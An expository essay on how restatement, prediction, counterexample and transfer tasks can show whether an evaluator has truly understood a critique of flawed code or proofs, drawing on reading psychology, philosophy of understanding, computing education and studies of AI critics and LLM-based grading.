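# Prediction and Counterexample Tasks as Tests of Whether an Evaluator Has Understood a Flaw

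## What it means to understand a flaw, and four ways to test it

Prediction and counterexample tasks test whether an evaluator has understood what is wrong with a piece of work, such as an argument or a program. The evaluator, who may be a person or an AI system, reads a critique that explains what is wrong and why, then judges the work. Evaluators may agree with the critique because they see why the work fails, because the critique sounds right, or because the critic is usually right. The verdict is the same in each case, so one can ask the evaluator a further question to tell these cases apart. The question might ask the evaluator only to repeat the critique, or it might ask for something the critique does not contain, such as a new input on which the program gives a wrong answer.

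Teachers have always had trouble telling whether students understand a criticism or merely accept it. The same problem now arises in supervising AI, because AI systems write many of the critiques and often know more about the work than the evaluator does. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, reasoning that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. When a summary contained a deliberately planted flaw, people who saw the model's critiques found it 45% of the time, against 27% for people working alone. They could adopt a critique by clicking a button, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. That doesn't necessarily mean people were careless, since a good critique needs no editing, and the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with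 the model's help valid, against 73% of those written without it. But adopting a critique required only a click, which doesn't show whether the person understood the criticism.

AI critics have improved a lot since then. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that their models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, though the models also invented bugs that could mislead people. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. A reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also raised more incorrect points than that human did. An evaluator who accepts everything from such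 a critic will make some mistakes, though fewer than one who dismisses everything.

Understanding a critique can require specialist knowledge, as a case in cryptography shows. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Gemini model reviewed a preprint on SNARGs, very short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The preprint's definition required certain digests of a proof to match for every choice of random numbers, but its construction made them match only with high probability. An evaluator could repeat that description without seeing why the gap is fatal. The security argument assumed that each digest was unique, so an attacker who found one of the rare bad random values could pass off a false statement as proved. Two outside cryptographers, whose help most evaluators would not have, confirmed the flaw and separated it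 from less relevant complaints the model had raised. The preprint's authors then agreed.

People without that kind of expertise rely on other cues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's output was accurate. Looking things up doesn't reliably help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched a GPT-4 model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Both experiments used answers rather than critiques, but people would probably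 defer to critiques in the same way.

A verdict alone doesn't show whether an evaluator has understood a flaw. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if people who oversee AI research agents record only "accept" or "reject", a result that somebody checked looks the same as one that somebody rubber-stamped. Agreement between evaluators doesn't help much either. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper from the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have understood the same problem or just relied on the same text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that experiments on supervising AI have mostly scored whether judges reach the right verdict, and have seldom checked whether a judge who rejects flawed work has found the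 real flaw. They worry that a judge who was right for a bad reason can't be relied on to be right in the next case.

### Four tasks on one example

Suppose a program receives a set of coin values and an amount, and should pay that amount in as few coins as possible. It uses a greedy method, which means that at each step it takes the largest coin that still fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 10, this always uses the fewest coins. A critic objects that taking the largest coin can leave a remainder that needs many small coins, and gives the example of paying 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4. The program pays 4+1+1, which uses three coins, but 3+3 uses only two.

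A **restatement task** asks the evaluator to repeat or paraphrase the critique. "It grabs the biggest coin and then gets stuck with ones, so for 6 it uses three coins when two would do" is a full pass, and the evaluator has not had to work anything out. (An own-words explanation asks for more than this, because it has to supply the links between the greedy step and the bad result.)

In a **prediction task**, the evaluator says on which given cases, or at which step, the work will fail. Suppose the coins are still 1, 3 and 4, and the options are the amounts 7, 8, 9 and 10. The program fails only on 10, where it pays four coins (4+4+1+1) instead of three (4+3+3). An evaluator who is matching on the word "remainder" in the critique may well pick 9, because the program pays 4+4+1 and ends up with a leftover 1. But no two of these coins make 9, so three coins is the best possible. An evaluator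 who has seen that the program's early choices can rule out a better combination may notice that 10 is the old 6 plus another 4. The program fails on every amount from 6 upward that leaves 2 when divided by 4. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so one question of this kind is a weak test.

A **counterexample task** asks the evaluator to construct a valid case on which the work fails, here a new set of coins and an amount. Coins of 1, 5 and 8 and the amount 10 work, because the program pays 8+1+1 when 5+5 uses fewer coins. Computing teachers set a similar exercise, the Refute problem, in which students see plausible but wrong code and look for an input that exposes the error. A failed attempt can also show what the evaluator has misunderstood. Suppose the evaluator offers coins of 1, 5 and 10 and the amount 9. The program pays 5+1+1+1+1, which fits the critic's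 phrase about a remainder that needs many small coins, but those coins offer no better way to pay 9, so the program's answer is correct. This evaluator has repeated the phrase without understanding the flaw. A few lines of code that try every combination can grade a counterexample to a program, but for an argument in prose, a person usually has to decide whether the proposed case meets the stated conditions.

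A **transfer task** asks the evaluator to recognise or apply the same flaw in different material. For example, someone packing a bag that holds 10 units of weight might always pick the item with the most value per unit of weight. One item has weight 6 and value 9, and two others each have weight 5 and value 7. The rule picks the heavy item (1.5 per unit against 1.4), which leaves 4 units of room, too little for either of the others, and a total value of 9. The two lighter items would have filled the bag and given a value of 14. Little of the critique's vocabulary applies here, because the problem has no coins or small change. The evaluator has to have understood the more general point that the choice that looks best at each step can rule out a better combination.

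### Memory for a text and a model of what it describes

Psychologists who study reading describe the difference these tasks are meant to test with two terms, *textbase* and *situation model*. The textbase is a reader's representation of the text's statements and how they connect. The situation model is a reader's representation of what the text describes, and building one usually takes knowledge that the text does not supply. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson use the example of two sentences about the heart: blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles through openings in the walls between them, and these valves open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase might recite the sentences by rote and report that they were about valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works without a picture of upper and lower chambers with a valve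 between each pair. In the coin case, the textbase holds "largest coin", "remainder" and "4+1+1". The situation model is closer to a working copy of the program that the reader can run on a new amount.

Sorting the tasks does not require the textbase and the situation model to be separate stores in the mind, and Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that they are. Wolfe and Mienko (2007), in *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, treat reproducing and paraphrasing a text as memory for it. They assess learning by changes in what the reader knows, which researchers often test with questions that the text does not answer directly. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, associate the textbase with remembering material much as one learned it, and the situation model with coming up with new examples and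 transferring knowledge to new situations. By that classification, restatement tests the textbase and the other three tasks test the situation model, but the classification does not show that the tasks behave as labelled.

Experimental evidence supports the underlying distinction, using a text not far removed from a critique of a program. In *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986) gave 64 students part of a manual for LISP, a programming language they did not know. Half expected to write a summary afterwards, and half expected to write and check LISP expressions. All then read test sentences and decided which had appeared in the manual word for word. Some sentences were paraphrases, some made a different statement that was still true of LISP, and some were false of LISP. Distinguishing a paraphrase from a true statement that the manual never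 made requires memory of what the text expressed, while distinguishing that true statement from a false one requires some grasp of LISP's rules.

The researchers scored both abilities on a scale, d′, where 0 means that a reader cannot tell the sentences apart. Students who expected to summarise scored 0.84 on the text and 1.15 on the rules. Students who expected to program scored 0.25 and 1.42. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 minutes of unrelated work before the test, the students who expected to program again did better on the rules, but the two groups no longer differed reliably in their memory for the text. The result for the rules matters more here because it shows that what readers expect to do with a text affects how well they model its subject. An evaluator who expects to break the program may therefore read the critique differently from one who expects to repeat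 it.

The summarisers had prepared only to restate, but their 1.15 shows that they still learned a fair amount about LISP. People who can restate a critique often understand it, at least in part, but restatement is an unreliable test because people who do not understand the critique can often restate it too.

Readers also draw many inferences only when something calls for them. In Kintsch and Rawson's example, a reader who learns that clouds gathered and the sky turned dark does not necessarily infer rain, but once the text mentions a downpour, the same reader readily infers that the clouds caused it. An evaluator may therefore have everything needed to predict that 10 fails and never have thought about 10. The tester has to ask for predictions instead of waiting for them to appear in the evaluator's comments.

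### What it takes to separate understanding from recall

Recall here means reproducing the critique's content from memory, with or without understanding it. A task separates understanding from recall to the extent that evaluators who understand the flaw pass it more often than evaluators who only remember the critique. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass measures this by dividing the pass rate of the first group by that of the second. If the ratio is 1, a pass is no evidence of understanding.

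As an invented example, suppose 200 evaluators have read the coin critique, and 100 understand it while the other 100 only remember it. If 90% of those who understand it and 70% of those who only remember it can restate it, 160 people pass a restatement test. Of these, 90 understand the critique, so passing raises the probability that an evaluator understands it from 50% to about 56%. If the test is instead to construct a failing case, and 70% of those who understand the critique and 10% of those who only remember it can do so, 80 people pass. Of these, 70 understand it, so passing raises the probability to about 88%.

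| Task (all figures invented) | Pass rate if they understand | Pass rate if they only remember | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| Constructing a failing case | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% | 25% |

The last column is surprisingly the same for restatement and construction. On restatement, 10 people who understand the flaw fail, along with 30 who don't, so a quarter of the 40 who fail understand it. On construction, 30 who understand it fail, along with 90 who don't, which is also a quarter. With these figures, construction, the harder task, is much better at confirming understanding but no better at ruling it out, and three times as many people who understand the flaw fail it.

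The starting belief also matters, because the odds that an evaluator understands the flaw after passing a task are the odds beforehand multiplied by the task's likelihood ratio. If only 20% of evaluators understood the flaw beforehand, the starting odds would be 1 to 4. Passing the restatement task would then raise the chance of understanding to 24%, and constructing a failing case would raise it to 64%.

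Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. No known experiment has given evaluators a critique and compared all four tasks, so the evidence is indirect and comes from research on reading, mathematics and computing education, and the evaluation of AI systems. The most important figure is the 10% of people who only remember the critique but can still construct a failing case. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that nobody in a given population answers correctly without understanding the concept. Using one would reduce the 10% to zero, and a pass would then be conclusive for that population. If the figure were 35% instead, the ratio would drop to 2, and a pass would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to only 67%.

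## The view that understanding shows in new cases

Some philosophers and computing teachers would test an evaluator with a case that the critique never mentioned. The philosophers would do so because they hold that understanding why something is so either is the ability to work out what happens in unfamiliar cases or brings that ability with it. If they are right, people who can only repeat a critique don't understand the flaw, and few of them should be able to produce a new failing case.

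### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Alison Hills argues for this view with an example that Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that someone believes this because a reliable authority said so and gave the correct reason, which is the suffering of animals under modern farming methods. Then a friend asks about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, and the person can't answer. Someone who saw how the reason supports the conclusion would at least know to find out whether fish suffer and whether the better conditions remove the suffering. The first person would easily pass a restatement task, and everything they believe about the matter is true, but Hills concludes that they don't understand why eating meat is wrong.

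According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Hills thinks that such a person lacks "cognitive control" over the link between reason and conclusion, which is the ability to work with that link and draw further inferences from it. For Hills, moral understanding involves explanation as well as new cases. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* lists the abilities in Hills's account as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. According to that article, even this list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-personal experience. Such experience probably matters less in judging a program than in ethics.

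James Woodward reaches a similar view by asking what makes something an explanation. In *Explanation*, he discusses John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so one can correctly deduce that Jones won't. But the pills don't explain this, because Jones wouldn't get pregnant without them either. For Woodward, an explanation works by showing how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. Moving the lamp that casts the shadow changes the shadow's length but not the pole's height, so the shadow doesn't explain the height of the pole.

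An evaluator can make the same mistake about a program. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy coin program fails on 6, 10, 14, 18 and so on. Someone who has seen a few of these amounts may notice that they are all even and that none is a multiple of 4. An evaluator can use this rule to predict every failure from 6 upward without knowing why it works. If the tester adds a coin worth 2, the program pays 6 as 4+2 and 10 as 4+4+2, and it never fails, because whatever is left after the 4s takes at most one more coin. The evaluator with the number rule still predicts failure on 6 and 10. An evaluator who knows that the program failed because it had to pay a leftover 2 in ones can see that the new coin fixes the problem. In a prediction task, a tester therefore learns more by changing something the failure depends on than by asking about more amounts with the same coins.

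Grimm connects Woodward's theory of explanation to understanding. He argues that people who grasp how one thing depends on another can typically answer what Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions, and that those who understand more can answer more of them. Grimm adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a fire chief tells a boy that faulty wiring burned down the boy's house. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why it burned down, since he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies that the boy understands a little if he sees that the house would have survived with sound wiring, and that the chief understands much more. A correct answer to a single easy what-if question may therefore show no more understanding than the boy has, and the tester has to decide whether that is enough for the verdict the evaluator must give.

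Grimm reads "cause" broadly, so that it covers other kinds of dependence, such as the way a painting's beauty depends on its colours. On this reading, the view can apply to arguments, even though a gap in a proof doesn't cause a false conclusion in the way that bad wiring causes a fire. The chapter *General Interventionist Theory* tries to extend Woodward's account to explanations in mathematics. Testing requires only that one can change a step or an assumption in an argument and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

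*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a more recent account of what this ability rests on. It defines understanding a domain as having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, one that helps a person make predictions about the domain and compress information about it. Prediction and compression go together because people don't need to store separately what they can predict. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's long records of planetary positions to three laws, which can also be used to calculate positions of Venus that Brahe never recorded. A stenographer could shorten the same records by copying them in shorthand, but nobody could use the shorthand to predict those unrecorded positions.

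An evaluator who sums up a critique in one line may have found the principle behind the flaw or may only have shortened the paragraph, and the line can read the same either way. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about exams, where two people can have the same record of right answers and still differ in how they would handle a new problem. Only the one with a model of the domain can be expected to keep answering correctly.

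### Why being told is not enough

An evaluator who reads a correct critique is given the right reason by testimony, from someone who may well understand it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Myles Burnyeat's view that telling someone when the train arrives normally gives them that knowledge, but expressing one's understanding doesn't normally give it to the listener. Linda Zagzebski holds that people have to see the connections for themselves. Hills adds that if understanding is an ability, it should be about as hard to pass on by talking as other abilities are.

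Grimm gives a reason to doubt that a longer critique could solve the problem by spelling out the connection too. Suppose someone doesn't bother to add 207 and 86 and takes a friend's word that the answer is 293. The friend then says that the answer couldn't have been anything else. The listener has accepted a second true statement and still doesn't see why the sum must be 293. Grimm also mentions Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, whose lesson is that accepting an argument's premises is different from seeing that its conclusion follows. Similarly, an evaluator might accept every sentence of a critique, including the one that says how the others fit together, without seeing how they fit.

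Grimm even wonders whether the boy in the fire example believes what the chief said, or only that whatever the chief just said is true. Some evaluators who defer to a critic seem to be in the same position. They accept that the program is broken in whatever way the critique describes, and they can repeat the description if asked.

A good counterargument is that people sometimes understand something just by being told it. If someone arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic", the people waiting understand at once why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that telling works when the listener already has the right concepts. An experienced programmer may need only to hear that a program takes the largest coin first. For that reader, a good critique does supply understanding, and a test will only confirm it. But a tester usually doesn't know whether an evaluator has the necessary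 background. The case for testing with new material requires only that a correct critique can leave some readers without understanding.

### Refute problems

The Refute problem is a practical version of this idea from computing education. It asks students to find an input that exposes faulty code. Kumar (2021) proposed it in *Refute* as an alternative to a common exercise in which students explain in plain English what some code does.

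Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list that contains at least one number. The code stores a value that starts at 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. The list −3, −7 is a counterexample. Neither number is bigger than 0, so the code returns 0, when the right answer is −3. A student who has noticed only that the flaw involves negative numbers might offer −3, 5, but the code correctly returns 5 for that list, because it fails only when every number is negative. An empty list would not count as a counterexample, because the task rules it out.

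A Refute problem reverses the usual what-if question, in which the tester chooses a change and the evaluator works out the result. The student must instead find a change that makes the code go wrong, which requires understanding both what the task asks for and what the code does. *Understanding Refute Problem Difficulty for Learners in Indian Computing Education* (Kumar, Sangeetha and Agarwal, 2026) cites earlier work as showing that Refute problems can assess both kinds of comprehension, but adds that little is known about what makes one problem harder than another.

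Refute problems also suit large classes. In *Helping Students Develop a Critical Eye with Refute Questions*, Kumar and Raman (2023) say that software can often grade the problems, and that they can work at any level from school to graduate courses. A grading program can check that the student's input is allowed, run it through both the faulty code and a correct solution, and accept it if the outputs differ. The program can accept any of the endlessly many lists that would work, because it never compares the student's list with a model answer.

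Plain-English explanations also come in many acceptable forms, but somebody has to judge how much understanding each one shows. "It doesn't handle negative numbers properly" is a reasonable description of the flaw in the code above. Both the student who would offer −3, −7 and the student who would offer −3, 5 could write that sentence. A marker might give them the same grade, but the two lists distinguish them immediately. This seems to be the best practical argument for Refute problems, although a more demanding question might have drawn a more precise explanation from the first student.

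Because many answers are acceptable, there is also no single answer to memorise. This helps less if the critique already gives an example, because an evaluator could change −3, −7 to −4, −8 and pass. A student with a computer might also find a failing list by trying inputs until one worked. Kumar and Raman treat it as an open research question whether Refute questions can cover the whole range from tracing code line by line to explaining it. The title of Kumar's paper presents them as an alternative to explanation, but that doesn't establish that the two measure the same thing.

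AI has given teachers a new reason to be interested in Refute problems. Kumar and Raman ask whether criticising other people's code matters more now that GitHub Copilot, an AI system, also writes code. ICCE2025's *The 1st Workshop on Assessments with Refute Problems* (2025), a call for participants from an education conference, cites research suggesting that software developers often spend more time understanding and criticising other people's code than writing their own, and that experienced developers can quickly judge an AI's suggestions. Students who let an AI write their programs may skip the careful thought about the problem and its solution that would teach them to do the same. The organisers think that Refute problems may help students learn this, and that teachers could adapt them to subjects outside computing. These are reasons to try the exercise, but not evidence that students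 who do well on it become better judges of AI-written code.

Classroom pass rates also don't carry over directly to evaluators who have read a critique. A Refute problem normally leaves the student to find the flaw, so a student may fail because they never spotted it, even though they would have understood it easily if someone had pointed it out. An evaluator can't fail for that reason, because the critique describes the flaw.

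### The same flaw in two proofs

Many arguments have no code to run, but an evaluator can still encounter the same flaw in new material. A well-known false proof that all horses are the same colour uses mathematical induction. Induction establishes a claim for a starting number, then shows that whenever the claim holds for a number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. If both parts are sound, the claim holds for every number from the starting number upward.

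The claim is that the horses in any group of *n* share a colour. This is trivially true for one horse. Suppose it is true of every group of *n* horses, and take a group of *n* + 1. The first *n* horses share a colour, and so do the last *n*. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so the two colours must be the same, and all *n* + 1 horses match.

A critic explains that the argument breaks at the step from one horse to two. With two horses, the smaller groups are the first horse alone and the second horse alone. They have no common member, so nothing links their colours. Every later step is sound. With three horses, for example, one group is the first and second horses and the other is the second and third, so the second horse links them. An evaluator can memorise the answer "from 1 to 2, because the groups don't overlap" in a few seconds.

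The tester now presents a parallel "proof" that any *n* different points lie on one straight line, and asks where it breaks. The claim is true for one point, and also for two, because a line can be drawn through any two points. For the induction step, suppose that any *n* points lie on a line, and take *n* + 1 points. The first *n* lie on a line, and so do the last *n*. The points in the middle lie on both lines, so the two are the same line, and all *n* + 1 points lie on it.

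The argument fails in going from 2 points to 3. Call the points A, B and C. The first group is A and B, and the second is B and C. They share only B, and many lines pass through a single point, so the line through A and B need not be the line through B and C. The step from 3 to 4 is sound because the groups share two points, which is enough to fix a line. If any three points lay on a line, any four would too.

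Someone who has memorised the first answer will say "from 1 to 2", which is wrong because the proof established the case of two points separately. Someone who remembers only the reason will look for groups that don't overlap and won't find any. To answer correctly, an evaluator has to see that the horse proof needs the two groups to share enough members to settle the property. One horse is enough to settle a colour, but one point is not enough to settle a line. The evaluator can then apply the same principle to points on a flat surface, no three of them on a line. Any three such points lie on exactly one circle. A similar induction seems to prove that any number of them lie on one circle, but it must fail in going from 3 to 4, where the groups share only two points.

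A tester can also apply Woodward's kind of question to the original proof by asking whether the rest of the argument would work if somebody had checked every pair of horses and found that each pair matched in colour. The answer is yes, because every step from 2 upward is sound. An evaluator who took the critique to mean that induction doesn't apply to horses, or who rejected the proof only because horses obviously differ in colour, would probably say no.

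The wording of these questions matters. If the points proof had started from one point and used the induction to reach two, the step from 1 to 2 would have been faulty, because the two groups would share no points. That step's conclusion would still have been true, but "from 1 to 2" would have been a fair answer to the question of where the reasoning first breaks. Even in the version given here, an evaluator who remembers "it's the first step of the induction" can locate the break without understanding it. The tester should therefore also ask what goes wrong at that step. The test then requires some explanation again, but of a proof that the critique never discussed.

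### Ability as a sign of understanding

Some philosophers would object that this view confuses understanding with its effects. Queloz and Beckmann make this distinction themselves, though they think that understanding supports prediction. They reject Robert Brandom's view that understanding is simply practical mastery. Competence concerns what people manage to do, while understanding concerns how their minds are organised, and competence can have other sources. Achilles, for example, is reliably good in battle largely because of his strength and reflexes. Similarly, an evaluator might find a failing case by luck or drill, while another who understands the flaw might run out of time.

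Others doubt that these abilities are special to understanding. According to Morita's summary, Emily Sullivan argues that knowing a proposition already requires the abilities that Hills reserves for understanding why. Kareem Khalifa, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the abilities "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test an explanation. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, philosophers may have to distinguish knowledge from understanding in a different way. Testers can still use new cases much as before, because an evaluator who can't handle any of them lacks something important, whether or not it is called understanding.

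The reply to the first objection is that a test needs only a sign of understanding, just as a doctor can use a fever to help detect an infection without believing that the fever is the infection. Queloz and Beckmann treat prediction as such a sign. They say that people rely on indicators because nobody can observe a mental model directly, and they call success in forecasting new data the most direct evidence of such a model. Their other indicators are explaining by principles, handling hard cases, answering what-if questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. (The last needs some care, since an evaluator who answers "from 1 to 2" to every induction puzzle also errs in a pattern.) They argue that these signs work because doing all of these things consistently without a model of the domain is difficult, at least for human beings.

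That reply gives up the guarantee that someone who reliably handles new cases understands. It treats the ability as only a sign of understanding, so the ability's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which may differ between tasks and between people and AI systems. Queloz and Beckmann's list also includes explanation, and Hills counts it among the abilities that make up understanding, so neither account shows that a failing case is better evidence than a good explanation. Defending that claim requires showing that people who only remember a critique find it harder to produce a new failing case than an explanation that sounds right.

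## The view that a good explanation shows as much

On a rival view, explaining a flaw in one's own words can show as much understanding as finding a new failing case, and sometimes more. A failing case proves that the work is wrong, but it doesn't show why, or how many other cases fail for the same reason.

The code that should return the largest number in a list starts its stored value at 0, so it fails on the list −3, −7. An evaluator who knows only that it fails on that list might start the stored value at −100 instead, which fixes this case but not −200, −300. Another evaluator might explain that no number below 0 can replace the starting value, so the code fails whenever every number is negative. This explanation covers both lists and suggests a repair that always works, which is to start from the first number in the list.

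An evaluator can also find a failing case by accident. Suppose the code also skips the last number in the list, a fault the critique doesn't mention. An evaluator who wrongly believes that any negative number makes the code fail offers the list −3, 5. The code skips the 5 and returns 0, so a grading program accepts the list as a counterexample. The evaluator has passed because of a fault they don't know about, and a sentence of explanation would have revealed their mistake.

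This argument applies only to explanations that do more than restate the critique. For the coin program, an evaluator might add that the program never undoes its choice of a coin, so it misses any shorter combination that begins with a smaller coin. A marker therefore has to look for something that is not in the critique. If every step of the reasoning were already there, an evaluator could give a complete explanation just by repeating it.

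### Explaining code in plain English

Programming teachers have a standard exercise of this kind, the "explain in plain English" question, in which students read a short piece of code, usually one function with an uninformative name such as "foo", and say what it does. According to van der Werf (2025), in *Variables and variable naming in introductory programming education*, students should summarise the code's purpose rather than go through it line by line. If the code adds up the numbers in a list that are above 0, "it sums the positive numbers" is a good answer. A weaker answer is "it sets x to zero, loops through the list, and adds the value to x if it's bigger than zero". Every part of that is true, but the student may not have seen what the lines do together. Researchers call the first kind of answer relational and the second multistructural.

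Students who give relational answers also tend to be better at writing code, though van der Werf notes that nobody knows why. One skill may help the other, or both may depend on a third. Van der Werf also cites a study in which students thought aloud while programming. Some got their programs to work by trial and error without understanding the concepts they were supposed to be learning. People can find a failing input in the same way, which is one reason to ask for explanations.

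Smith and Zilles's *Code Generation Based Grading* (2023) describes how one American course marks these answers. An answer gets marks only if it is correct, unambiguous and high-level. "It filters the numbers" is ambiguous because it doesn't say which numbers the code keeps. A student who says that a function divides the sum of a list by its length gets no marks, because the high-level answer is that the function finds the average.

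Programming courses' rule of favoring high-level explanations would work badly for explanations of flaws. "It gets the maximum wrong" is high-level but doesn't identify the fault. An evaluator has to identify the faulty step and explain how it leads to the wrong result, so a marker needs a different standard.

Marking is also slow. In the course that Smith and Zilles studied, at least two trained assistants typically marked each answer and settled their disagreements. Omissions are particularly hard to interpret. In van der Werf's study of a Python course with 182 participants, students often mentioned what a program printed but less often where it assigned variables or asked for input. They seem to have picked out what they thought important. If an evaluator's explanation leaves out a link in the reasoning, the marker can't easily tell whether the evaluator missed it or thought it too obvious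 to mention.

Multiple-choice questions would avoid the marking problem, but *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) rejects them for its naming task because the options suggest what to look for in the code. Requiring explanations also puts people who write badly at a disadvantage, and *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) presents Refute problems as a way to avoid this.

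Software can do some of the marking. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, cite earlier work in which the best automatic graders agreed with human markers on 86% to 88% of plain-English answers. The remaining disagreement limits how much a pass can show. Suppose that everyone who understands a flaw explains it well, nobody else does, and the grader misgrades 14% of each group. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 86 divided by 14, or about 6, even though the explanations separate the two groups perfectly. Orgill and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students learned less when a grader wrongly accepted their answers, since people rarely question a mark in their favour.

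### Testing an explanation by turning it into code

Smith and Zilles proposed a way to grade students' explanations of code without judging the prose. They ask a language model, GPT-4, to write a function that does what the explanation describes, then run it on the teacher's test cases. The student gets full marks if the function passes every test and no marks otherwise. Teachers can choose tests to set how much detail they require. For example, if the original function returns −1 when it can't find an item, a test for that case will fail students who don't mention it.

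Smith and Zilles tried the method on 6,380 old exam answers to 42 questions. Its agreement with human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were answers that the method accepted and people had rejected, largely because it gave credit for line-by-line descriptions. In a few cases, the method rejected answers that people had accepted. One was "return the substring that is in between y and z", for which GPT-4 often wrote code that looked for the letters y and z, when the student meant the variables with those names.

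In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the method in a New Zealand course with 889 students. Students had up to 20 attempts at each of eight tasks. Between 96% and 99.8% solved each task, usually in one or two attempts. The researchers also sorted 1,600 of the explanations by level of understanding. Explanations that contained misconceptions almost never produced working code, while relational explanations nearly always did. This is good evidence that the method can catch people who have misunderstood.

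It is much worse at catching people who have only copied. Some students recited the code line by line or pasted in parts of it, and their answers passed more often than they failed. Others seem to have pasted in an AI-written explanation, with phrases such as "Here's a breakdown of how the code works". The tests check whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the program, and a recitation may contain all of it. An evaluator who copied out a detailed critique would have the same advantage.

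A second check can catch some of the recitation. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split each explanation into segments and match them to lines of code. An explanation with many segments probably describes the code line by line, while one that matches the code as a whole probably describes its purpose. The resulting classifications agreed with human labels 81% of the time. The check wouldn't catch someone who had memorised a good one-line summary.

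### Whether the model repairs a vague explanation

Another weakness of the method is that a capable model may write the right code from a poor explanation. The clearest evidence comes from *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, in which Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) asked 366 students to explain a function by giving it a better name of at most ten words. One function counted how many strings in a list had a given length. The name "count_strings" leaves out the length, but GPT-4o still wrote the correct function. It was also told that the function took a list of strings and a whole number, and there are few obvious uses for that number other than comparing it with the strings' lengths. Similarly, the name "find_distance_to_zero" was enough for GPT-4o to write a function that made every number in a list positive.

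The researchers then had the model write five functions from each name and required all five to pass. This removed many of the false passes, including "count_strings", and rejected few good answers. It didn't remove "count_same_length", which omits what is being counted and what the length must match. They ran the model at its least random setting, so the five attempts probably covered fewer readings of each name than they could have. They also concede that they judged the names harshly, since a person who could see the function's inputs might have found "count_strings" clear enough.

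*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) seems to support the opposite view. The researchers analysed descriptions from a set of 1,749 that 80 students had written to get a model to produce code, and noted which facts about the task each one contained. Descriptions that lacked a necessary fact almost always failed, while replacing a student's technical terms with other words made little difference. One student described how to add up a grocery bill with tax but didn't mention rounding to two decimal places. The code failed its tests until the student added a sentence about rounding.

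These results are compatible if models fill in a missing detail when the context makes it easy to guess. The inputs to the counting function almost revealed the missing detail, whereas a bill can be rounded or left unrounded. The model that wrote the students' code was also much older than GPT-4o, and newer models are probably better at filling in such details.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured the effect of removing a necessary detail from each of 164 well-known programming tasks. One task originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and the vague version asked for the product of its digits. For 3526, these are 15 and 180. Across six models, the share of programs that passed the original tests fell by only 4 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4's share, for example, fell from 73% to 60%. Some of the models may have seen these public tasks in training,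 which would make the missing details easier to supply. On another 164 tasks, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 29 points, but none of the other five models lost more than 4.

Models usually don't reveal that they are guessing. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models wrote code without asking what the user meant in over 63% of ambiguous cases. Comparing several attempts can expose some of the guesses, but not those the model makes every time. Yang and colleagues found that two programs GPT-4 wrote from the same description gave different test results 28% of the time when the description was ambiguous, against 14% when it was clear. In *StudentEval* (2023), a model given one student's description wrote at least seven functions that behaved differently, and the student had passed partly by luck.

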